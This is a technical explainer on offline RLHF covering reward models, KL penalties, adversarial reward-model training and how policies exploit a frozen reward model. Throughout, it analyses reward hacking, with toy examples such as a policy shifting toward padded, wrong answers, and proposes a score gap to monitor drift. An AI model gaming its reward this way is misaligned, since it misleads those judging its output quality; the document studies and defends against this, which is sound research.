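# Adversarial training of a reward model and a policy against distribution shift in offline RLHF

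## Reward models, policies and training on a fixed set of comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits tasks where nobody can write a rule that separates good answers from bad ones. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide it into three steps: people judge samples of the language model's output, a reward model learns to predict those judgements, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that the reward model predicts favourable judgements of its output. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. The language model being trained is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions.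 Here an action is a whole response.

In offline RLHF, people finish judging responses before training starts. As the policy trains, its responses become less like the ones people judged. Because of this distribution shift, the reward model ends up scoring text unlike anything in its training data, and the policy can then get higher scores without producing better responses, which is called reward hacking. One remedy is to keep training the reward model too, on the policy's recent responses paired with trusted answers. The idea comes from adversarial training, in which two models learn as opponents.

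### From comparisons to scores

The training data consists of preference pairs, each with two responses to one prompt and a label for the preferred one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Asked who the South African president is, Flan-T5-XXL, an older open model, answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer, but the label does not record by how much or why.

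Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, popularised the present form of RLHF on Atari games and simulated robots. They asked for comparisons because people gave these much more consistently than absolute scores. To get from comparisons back to scores they used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

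$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. If a reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5, the difference is 1.5. Since σ(1.5) is about 0.82, the model predicts that roughly 82 in 100 annotators would prefer the Ramaphosa answer. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to estimate how often one beats the other.

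Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, averaged over the preference pairs. In the example the loss is 0.20, and it would have been 1.70 if the annotator had chosen Zuma. Each update raises the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's. The change is large when the reward model gave the annotator's choice a low probability, and it shrinks towards zero as that probability approaches 1.

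This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the predicted probability at 0.82, so a raw score of 7 means nothing by itself. The labels are also noisy. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a large pretrained language model and asked people to pick the best of four texts. On two of their tasks, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with their hired labellers 38% of the time on one task and 46% on the other, where guessing would give 25%.

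### From scores to a policy

Given a reward model, the standard objective for the policy $\pi$ is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The expectation is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second term is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the model from which training began. The constant β sets the penalty's weight. Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty to each response by subtracting $\beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ from the score. At β = 0.1, their setting for summaries of news articles, a response ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference policy loses about 0.23 points. They gave several reasons for the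 penalty, including that it keeps the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid.

The objective has an exact solution, which Liu and colleagues write out:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The exponential is worth a moment's attention. If the reward model overrates one response by half a point and β is 0.1, the best policy under this objective inflates that response's odds against a correctly scored rival by a factor of e⁵, or nearly 150. A larger β shrinks the factor, and also shrinks what the policy gains from the scores that are right. The penalty limits how far an error can carry the policy, but the error stays in the reward model.

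### Two meanings of "offline"

"Offline" can describe how people's labels are collected. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) defines this sense formally. In offline RLHF, the comparisons form a fixed log of responses from the starting policy, and the fitted reward model doesn't affect what the log contains. In online RLHF, each new comparison uses responses from the current policy, and the reward model is refitted to all the comparisons gathered so far.

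Early experiments found that it could matter a great deal whether comparisons were all collected before training or gathered during it. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward and the trained systems behaved bizarrely. In Pong, one sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Ziegler and colleagues saw no difference on simple style tasks, such as continuing a story cheerfully. On summaries of Reddit posts, however, labellers preferred the policy trained with online labels (71% of the time according to the paper's introduction, 64% according to its table of results). Ziegler and colleagues warn that training runs vary a good deal and that they could not afford many repeats with human labellers.

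"Offline" can also describe how the policy trains, whatever the source of the labels. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, use it for methods that fit the policy to stored responses, as against those that generate new ones at every step. The main methods are these:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples responses from the current policy, scores them and makes the better ones more probable, with a limit on the size of each update. It also trains a value network, which estimates the score to expect.
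- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a simplification of PPO. It drops the value network and compares each response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt.
- Rejection sampling draws several responses to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest score and fine-tunes the policy to imitate it. The samples come from the policy, but in bulk, before the fine-tuning.
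- RRHF works on ranked responses. It penalises the policy for giving a worse response a higher probability than a better one, and adds a term for imitating the best.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It rearranges the exact solution above to express the score through the policy's own probabilities, and minimises the Bradley-Terry loss directly on preference pairs:

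$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

A method can be offline in one sense and online in the other. PPO with a frozen reward model uses offline labels but samples online. This combination is the most exposed to distribution shift, because the policy produces new text at every step and the reward model is not trained on any of it. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proposes a method that is offline in both senses. It scores a stored set of responses once with a reward model and fine-tunes the policy on the result. The paper reports that this is more stable than PPO and needs less compute.

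Stored samples avoid much of the trouble of online training, but they mostly don't work as well. *Humanline* (2025) summarises recent comparisons in which online training achieves better peak performance but takes more computing and time and is less stable. Using fresh samples seems to matter more than the choice of algorithm. DPO on new samples closes much of the gap with PPO, while PPO on static data does about as well as ordinary DPO.

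Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary DPO with an iterative version, in which a reward model picks the best and worst of the policy's new responses for the next round of training. Both versions started from the same preference pairs, and the iterative version performed better. They argue that this was partly because the reward model judged generated responses more accurately than the scores implicit in a DPO-trained policy. Their policies were small (1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters), and they used another reward model instead of human judges. Still, the result is a reason to try repairing a reward model that has become inaccurate on the policy's new responses before switching to a method without one.

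### The price of fresh labels

The usual fix is to show people the policy's latest responses and buy new comparisons. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about half a million dollars and might run for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Lambert adds that teams expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. Meta's Llama 2 (2023) went through 14 such stages of collection.

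*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a human-labelled sample costs about $1.30, counting only the annotators' labour. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built a large preference dataset, reports 10 to 70 cents a pair. Its annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair and produced 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months. At those rates, 10,000 new comparisons would cost between $1,000 and $13,000 and take three to five weeks. During that time, either policy training pauses or the policy drifts further. For a well-funded laboratory, the delay is probably a bigger problem than the cost.

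Ziegler and colleagues tried to remove the delay by collecting labels throughout training. They retrained the reward model 19 times and paused policy training whenever labels fell behind schedule. They later advised against this approach because a bug in any one part stopped everything, and they often discovered bad labelling only after a run had finished. They recommended collecting labels in batches instead and freezing the reward model between batches, which brings back a milder form of the original problem.

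A language model can also label the comparisons. Banerjee and colleagues paid one to two cents per synthetic pair, including the text of the conversation, and the synthetic data did at least as well as the human data at every budget where they tried both. But the gains flattened out within a few hundred dollars. They attribute this to a limit on how much can be learned from one generator and one judge, regardless of the number of pairs.

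### Two models trained as opponents

The adversarial remedy takes its design from generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, invented for producing images. A generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into samples. A discriminator $D$ receives a mixture of real and generated samples and outputs the probability that each is real. The authors compare the pair to counterfeiters and police. Both work on one quantity, which the discriminator's training pushes up and the generator's pushes down:

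$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathrm{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

With unlimited capacity, the game has a single solution, in which the generator reproduces the data distribution and the discriminator outputs one half for every input. In practice, training alternates between a few discriminator updates and one generator update. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that a generator trained too long against an outdated discriminator can collapse into producing nearly the same output every time. Training a policy against a frozen reward model is much like training a generator against an outdated discriminator.

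A discriminator can also be so strong that it confidently rejects every generated sample, which leaves the generator with almost no training signal. In theory, a generator facing a perfect discriminator minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between real and generated data, which is constant when the two do not overlap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest case, with all the real data at the point 0 and all the generated data at a point $t$. The divergence is the same for every $t$ other than 0, so it gives the generator no direction in which to move. The Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to move one distribution onto the other, is the distance from 0 to $t$, so it falls steadily as the two approach.

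The Wasserstein GAN uses this distance. In place of a classifier it has a critic $f$, which gives each sample a score with no upper or lower limit:

$$\min_G \max_{\|f\|_L \le K} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathrm{data}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z}[f(G(z))]$$

Training the critic widens the difference between the mean scores of real and generated samples, while training the generator narrows it. The condition under the "max" is a Lipschitz limit, which means the critic's score can change by at most $K$ times the distance between two inputs. Without this limit, the critic could widen the difference indefinitely by scaling up its scores. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) describes the original method of enforcing the limit, clipping the critic's weights to a fixed range; collapse is possible even when the limit is properly enforced.

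Images are easier than text in one respect. An image generator can learn by passing gradients back through the discriminator, but a language model picks discrete words, and gradients do not pass through such a choice. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, had worked out a version for policies that gets round this. In their method, GAIL, the discriminator separates the actions of a learning policy $\pi$ from those of an expert $\pi_E$. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) explains the change: the policy receives a reward for confusing the discriminator, and ordinary reinforcement learning maximises that reward. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023), which carries the idea over to RLHF with the reward model as the policy's opponent, gives the GAIL objective. With a prompt $x$ as the situation and a response $y$ as the action, it reads

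$$\min_{\pi} \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log D(x,y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_E(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log\big(1 - D(x,y)\big)\big] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

Here $D$ is the probability that the response came from the learner, the reverse of the GAN convention. The term $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, which rewards varied responses. For a language model, the expert is whoever wrote the trusted answers. GAIL trains a policy to resemble its expert, but the reward it learns need not match what people want. RLHF needs a reward that matches what people want, so even its adversarial versions use human preference pairs.

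A trusted answer of this kind is called a reference response, which is easy to confuse with the reference policy. Banerjee and colleagues use both. Their reference policy is a frozen model that supplies the probabilities in the denominators of the DPO loss. It is the model that training started from, and it may be quite poor. Their reference responses are the preferred answers in a test set, and a judge compares each trained model's output with them. A reference response is assumed to be a good answer, but that assumption can be wrong. In experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, labellers preferred the trained policy's summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written reference summaries 96% of the time, although the policy had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the post.

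## How a changing policy exploits a frozen reward model

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the responses in the preference pairs. Training corrects wrong scores for responses similar to many in the data, because those errors raise the loss. It has no such correction for responses unlike any in the data, so their scores depend on how the network extrapolates. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) found that neural reward models in small simulated environments gave spuriously high scores to situations outside their training data, which the paper calls "reward delusions".

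Policy training makes these errors matter more because it makes high-scoring responses more probable, whether they score highly because they are good or because the reward model overrates them. As overrated responses become common and underrated ones rare, the reward model's errors soon stop averaging out to zero on the policy's own responses, even if they did at the start. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how superficial features come to dominate the score far from the reward model's training data.

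In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much reward models trained on the same preference data disagree outside the range of that data. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, from different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times on the same data, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. On held-out summaries of Reddit posts, the 770-million-parameter models were about equally accurate (69.3% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points). Yet when two models from different pretraining runs ranked the same 16 summaries, they put a different one first more than half the time. Their rankings diverged further as a policy trained against one of them, especially under a weak KL penalty.

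### An example with three answers

Suppose users ask how long to boil an egg, and the policy can give three kinds of answer. One is correct, with a true quality of 1. One is vague, with a quality of 0. The third gives a wrong time among headings and padding, and its quality is −1. The reference policy gives the padded answer once in a thousand responses, and the few hundred preference pairs happen to include none. The reward model gives the correct and vague answers their true scores. But longer answers usually won in its training data, so it gives the padded answer a 3.

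The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective then gives the best policy for each penalty weight β:

| Policy | Correct | Vague | Padded | Mean score | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50.0% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| β = 1 | 72.4% | 26.6% | 1.1% | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| β = 1/2 | 80.4% | 10.9% | 8.8% | 1.07 | 0.72 |
| β = 1/3 | 53.9% | 2.7% | 43.5% | 1.84 | 0.10 |
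| β = 1/4 | 14.3% | 0.3% | 85.4% | 2.71 | −0.71 |

At first the policy replaces vague answers with correct ones, and score and quality rise together. Once few vague answers are left, most of the remaining gain in score comes from padding. The mean score rises at every step, so training would look healthy to someone watching only the score. A real policy has to sample the padded answer before it can learn to repeat it, but in a run of 100,000 responses, it would do so about a hundred times even if it never changed.

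### Why more of the same data does not help

A larger sample would eventually include some padded answers, but *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why that may not be enough. It treats reward hacking as covariate shift under a misspecified model. In covariate shift, the inputs change while the rule for labelling them stays the same. Here, the responses change while people's preferences stay the same. A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the true rule exactly, so fitting it is a compromise that gives common inputs more weight than rare ones. Similarly, when a straight line is fitted to the left end of a curve, more points from that end give a more precise estimate of the slope there but leave the line just as wrong on the right.

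Write $\pi^1$ for the starting policy, $\pi^i$ for the policy at a later step and $L^{\pi}(\theta)$ for the expected Bradley-Terry loss of a reward model with parameters $\theta$ on pairs drawn from $\pi$. With unlimited data from the starting policy, training finds the parameters $\theta^\circ$ that minimise $L^{\pi^1}$. The later policy needs the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise $L^{\pi^i}$. By definition,

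$$L^{\pi^i}(\theta^\circ) \;\ge\; L^{\pi^i}(\theta^*)$$

and the two sides are sure to be equal only while $\pi^i = \pi^1$, which normally means for the first policy update. In statistical terms, the fit is consistent for that update and inconsistent for every later one. Even unlimited comparisons and unlimited training may therefore not lead to the best policy.

Their correction reuses the old pairs and labels but multiplies each pair's loss by an importance weight:

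$$w(x, y_w, y_l) = \frac{\pi^i(y_w \mid x)\,\pi^i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi^1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi^1(y_l \mid x)}$$

If each response in a pair is ten times as likely under the current policy as under the starting one, the pair gets a weight of 100. The probability that people prefer $y_w$ is in both the numerator and denominator of the weight, so it cancels out. With unlimited data, the loss of the weighted fit converges to that of $\theta^*$. With limited data, the weights can be so uneven that a few pairs dominate the fit. Weighting also can't help with a kind of response that is missing from the pairs.

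Retraining the reward model after every policy update would take too much computation, so Ackermann and colleagues train the policy on 100,000 samples, calculate the weights, retrain the reward model and repeat. At each stage they also use the current policy as the new reference for the KL penalty, since the retrained reward model should be most accurate near it. A larger reward model, rather than people, labeled the data and judged the results. On Reddit summaries, a one-billion-parameter policy trained with ordinary PPO beat the reference responses 62.9% of the time, and three stages of the corrected method raised this to 73.6%. On a chatbot task the gains were only three or four points.

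For language models, most of the measured gain probably came from moving the reference policy rather than from the importance weights. To control the weights' variance, the language-model experiments raise each one to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 100 into 1.005 and a weight of a billion into 1.02. In a single-seed ablation, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, PPO with only the moving reference policy won 67.5%, and the full method won 68.6% after two stages and 71.7% after three. A follow-up, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), kept the reward model frozen on the same task and only reset the reference policy at intervals. Its one-billion-parameter policy went from 62.2% to 78.1%. The statistical argument for the weights is still sound, and they worked well in a two-dimensional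 toy problem when they were not flattened.

### Overrated poor responses and underrated good ones

Errors can also come from chance in the labels. If the true scores of two responses differ by 1, the Bradley-Terry model gives the worse one a 27% chance of winning any single comparison. Hundreds of comparisons would put the two in the right order, but the data rarely cover some responses. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) distinguishes two problems that this causes. In Type I reward hacking, a poor response with little coverage wins by luck, and the policy moves towards it. In Type II, a good response with little coverage loses by luck, and a policy that often gave it stops doing so.

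Type I and Type II failures can both provably occur with as few as three possible responses and true rewards between 0 and 1. In the Type I case, the data cover the best response well, but a single comparison wrongly favors a poor one. With a probability of at least about 10%, DPO and several related methods then produce a policy whose true reward is more than 0.15 below that of the best available policy, however large the dataset. In the Type II case, the starting policy is already the best available, and training lowers its true reward by more than 0.1 with the same minimum probability. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy prevents neither failure. The preference pairs may come from another model, so staying close to the starting policy may not keep the trained policy close to the data.

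Retraining the reward model on the policy's recent responses easily catches overrated responses, because the policy now produces them often. It can miss underrated good responses, because the policy has stopped producing them and they return to the training data only if a reference response happens to resemble them. Rashidinejad and Tian's algorithm treats the two errors separately, combining a cautious, worst-case reward with labels that shift during training until doubtful preference pairs no longer change the policy. It beat DPO by up to 13 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated chat benchmark.

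### The scaling curves of 2022

The classic measurement of reward hacking is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human labels was too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a GPT-3 policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score to measure real quality.

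They optimised in two ways: with PPO, and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and returns the one with the highest proxy score. To compare amounts of optimisation they used $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

with separately fitted coefficients $a$ and $b$ for each method. The coefficient $a$ sets the early gains and $b$ how quickly they wear off. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = a/2b$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ for PPO, and past it the gold score falls while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-$n$ formula on data up to $n$ = 1,000 and then tested it successfully at 60,000. The PPO formula cannot be right near the start, where it has an infinite slope.

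Larger proxies had a smaller $b$. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, since it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

If the proxy's errors were independent, normally distributed noise, optimisation would raise the gold score less than the proxy score, but the gold score would never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the observed decline, and most of $b$, to failures outside the training distribution. Their example is a proxy that learns "longer is better" from data in which that was true, then applies it to answers of any length.

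They used the PPO formula to estimate how much retraining the reward model would help. If people labeled new responses and the reward model were retrained $k$ times at evenly spaced points, the final gold score would rise by $b\,d\log k$. Retraining would repair the damage from the $b$ term but would not reduce the ordinary noise. They did not test this estimate, which assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same from round to round and that the distances add across rounds.

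Later work has filled in parts of this picture. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods such as DPO and found the same rise and fall without any separate reward model. The effect of the amount of data, which the 2022 experiments did not capture in a clean formula, is the subject of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They assume that the quality of responses is independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $n$ such draws exceeds the average by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$. Since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, no method can do better than pick the best of those, and a KL budget of $K$ sets a second limit of the same form:

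$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. The formula implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats (the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms).

Aouad and colleagues tested the data part with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for $M$, though $\log M$ did almost as well. They selected and reweighted stored samples instead of training a policy. The theory assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, whereas real reward models generalise. It also assumes that the pairs are fixed in advance, so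 its limit does not apply to comparisons chosen in response to changes in the policy's behaviour.

### How far a KL penalty helps

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. It acted much like early stopping, although they warned that this could depend on the training settings. The penalty is based on how far the policy moves, regardless of whether the move is an improvement. In the egg example, shifting 43% of the probability onto the padded answer moves the policy 2.6 nats from the reference policy, a fairly modest distance that equals the effect of choosing the best of 36 samples. Setting β = 1/2 gives a good result in this example, but choosing that value requires already knowing the size of the error.

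The KL penalty also slows training. According to the 2026 paper by Ackermann and colleagues, this is one reason the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards, such as checking a final answer in mathematics. Dropping it is riskier with a learned reward. In one of the paper's experiments, a small model learned grade-school mathematics from the scores of another small language model. Its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty and rose to 55.5% with one. On a chatbot task with a learned reward model, a three-billion-parameter policy beat the reference responses 44.2% of the time without a penalty and 52.8% with one. Both chatbot runs used early stopping, so the penalty must have done more than stop training sooner.

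Ackermann and colleagues instead propose penalising the size of the policy's gradient. They reason that spurious high scores tend to lie on narrow peaks, where a small change in the response changes the score a lot, and that penalising the gradient steers training towards flatter regions. This method reached 67.8% on the mathematics task and 59.2% on the chatbot task. They acknowledge that it could backfire where the reward model is wrong over a broad, flat region. A general bias towards long answers may well be such an error.

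### How far an ensemble helps

If reward models extrapolate differently, averaging several of them should cancel some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five. With the largest models and best-of-64 sampling on a Reddit summarization task, the summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time. The figure rose to 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run and 90% for one whose members were pretrained separately. Separate pretraining takes far more compute, but during reinforcement learning, real quality was least likely to fall while the reward score rose with these ensembles.

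The ensemble did not stop every kind of reward hacking. On a task for helpful assistants, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and dropped their numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer details has fewer to get wrong. Every member of the ensemble gave these changes higher scores, so averaging could not remove them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that far from the data all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. In one of the toy environments in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, however, an ensemble of five removed the failures completely.

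Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put the limit into a formula. If each of $J$ reward models has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two models' errors is $\rho$, the variance of the averaged error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

Adding members to the ensemble shrinks the first term towards zero, while the second approaches $\rho$. In their audit of real reward models, four were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.56, at which even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. In a separate test on mathematics problems, five models chose slightly better answers than one, but no more elaborate way of combining their scores clearly beat the plain average. This evidence is weak because the model that wrote the answers solved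 only 3% of the problems.

Disagreement between the members is an unreliable warning sign for the same reason. It reveals the errors that averaging already reduces, but not the ones the members share. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the members' scores can detect these shared errors. If all the members rate padded answers two points too high, their scores are exactly what they would be if padded answers really were two points better. Distinguishing the two cases requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a trusted answer to the same prompt.

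## The score gap as a measure of drift

A trusted answer gives a fixed point of comparison for the policy's scores. Someone monitoring a training run can collect prompts that have reference responses, sample the policy's answers to the same prompts, and score both sets with one reward model. The score gap is the mean score of the references minus the mean score of the policy's responses:

$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,r(x, y_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\Big]$$

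*Adversarial Preference Optimization* trains the reward model to widen the score gap and the policy to narrow it. The gap can also measure drift in an ordinary run where the reward model stays fixed.

A few prompts with large score differences can determine which side the mean gap favours. Suppose the policy outscores the reference by 0.5 on nine prompts out of ten, and the reference outscores the policy by 6 on the tenth. The mean gap is then 0.15 in favour of the references, although the policy scores higher on most prompts. The pairwise form of the gap avoids this by measuring how often a reference outscores the policy's response to the same prompt, which here is 10% of the time.

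The score gap is closely related to the AUC (area under the curve), a standard measure for classifiers. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen reference outscores a randomly chosen policy response, usually to a different prompt. An AUC of 1 means that every reference scores above every policy response, and 0.5 means that the scores do not separate the two groups. Below 0.5, the policy's responses tend to score higher, so the scores separate the groups as sharply at an AUC of 0.1 as at 0.9, but in reverse order.

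As in the Bradley-Terry model, σ turns each difference into the probability that a person would prefer the reference. In the ten-prompt example, these probabilities average 0.44, whereas applying σ to the mean gap gives 0.54. The average probability is the better number to compare with a win rate from human judges.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested how far such probabilities can be trusted. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with PPO. During training, they compared the predicted probability that the policy's response would beat a baseline with the win rate judged by another language model, DeepSeek-V3. The two matched at first, but the match weakened once the prediction passed about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points. Because their baseline was a sample from the reference policy, the 0.8 figure may not apply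 to a gap measured against trusted reference answers, but very large leads are unlikely to be more reliable there.

### Offsets and changes of scale

Because the Bradley-Terry loss constrains only differences between scores, training can leave each prompt with an arbitrary offset. A reward model might give every answer to a cooking question three points more than a comparable answer to a tax question, and its loss would be the same. In the score gap the offset $c(x)$ cancels:

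$$\big(r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}}) + c(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y) + c(x)\big) = r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}}) - r(x,y)$$

The policy's raw mean score lacks this protection, so it rises whenever a batch happens to contain more cooking questions. Differences between prompts also affect an AUC that pools scores across prompts. If the references score 1 and 11 on two prompts and the policy scores 0 and 10, the reference scores higher on both prompts, but the AUC is only 0.75 because it also compares the reference that scored 1 with the policy response that scored 10.

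The gap depends on the scale of the scores. If every score doubles, a gap of 0.8 becomes 1.6 and σ(gap) goes from 0.69 to 0.83, although no response has changed. This matters mainly after the reward model is retrained, because the new model may spread its scores more widely than the old one. The pairwise rate and the AUC depend only on the order of the scores, so doubling the scores does not change them. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the per-prompt differences also removes the effect of scale, and it keeps some information about the size of the lead.

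Some normalisations fix only the zero point. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) shifted its reward model's scores so that the reference summaries averaged zero. The policy's mean score on those posts is then the score gap with its sign reversed, in the reward model's own units.

Normalising can also change training. When Fu and colleagues standardised the reward by its running mean and standard deviation, the policy still collapsed, winning 0.03% of length-adjusted comparisons with its starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 0.1% for raw scores. Using the σ form as the reward gave a win rate of 70.8%, because a policy gains almost no reward by extending a lead that is already large. A running mean is also a poor choice for monitoring because it rises with the policy's scores and hides the drift. Any mean or standard deviation used for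 the gap should therefore come from the start of the run.

### Closing gaps and reversals

Take an invented run with a frozen reward model, in which the references average 2.0:

| Policy updates | References | Policy | Gap | σ(gap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| 500 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 3.1 | −1.1 | 0.25 |

For a typical prompt, the reward model at first gives the reference a 69% chance of winning. That chance falls to close to 50% after 500 updates and to 25% after 1,000.

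In the first 500 updates, the policy may have learned to give better answers. It may also have learned to give longer ones because the reward model overrates length. Either would close the gap. Usually both probably happen, and the scores alone are not enough to tell how much each contributed.

After 1,000 updates, the policy's responses score well above the references. If the references are better answers, the reward model must be wrong about one set or the other. The error is more likely to be in the scores of the policy's responses, because training selected them for high scores. If the references are mediocre, the policy may have overtaken them by improving, which is the goal of training.

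The egg-boiling example shows both cases. Suppose every reference is a correct answer, with a score and a true quality of 1. From the reference policy down to β = 1/4, the gap is 0.50, 0.24, −0.07, −0.84 and −1.71, while the policy's true quality is 0.50, 0.71, 0.72, 0.10 and −0.71. The gap turns negative just before quality collapses, and this is a valid warning because no answer is better than a correct one. Now suppose half the references are vague, so the references average 0.5 overall. The gap starts at zero and falls to −0.26 by β = 1, where the policy really is better than its references.

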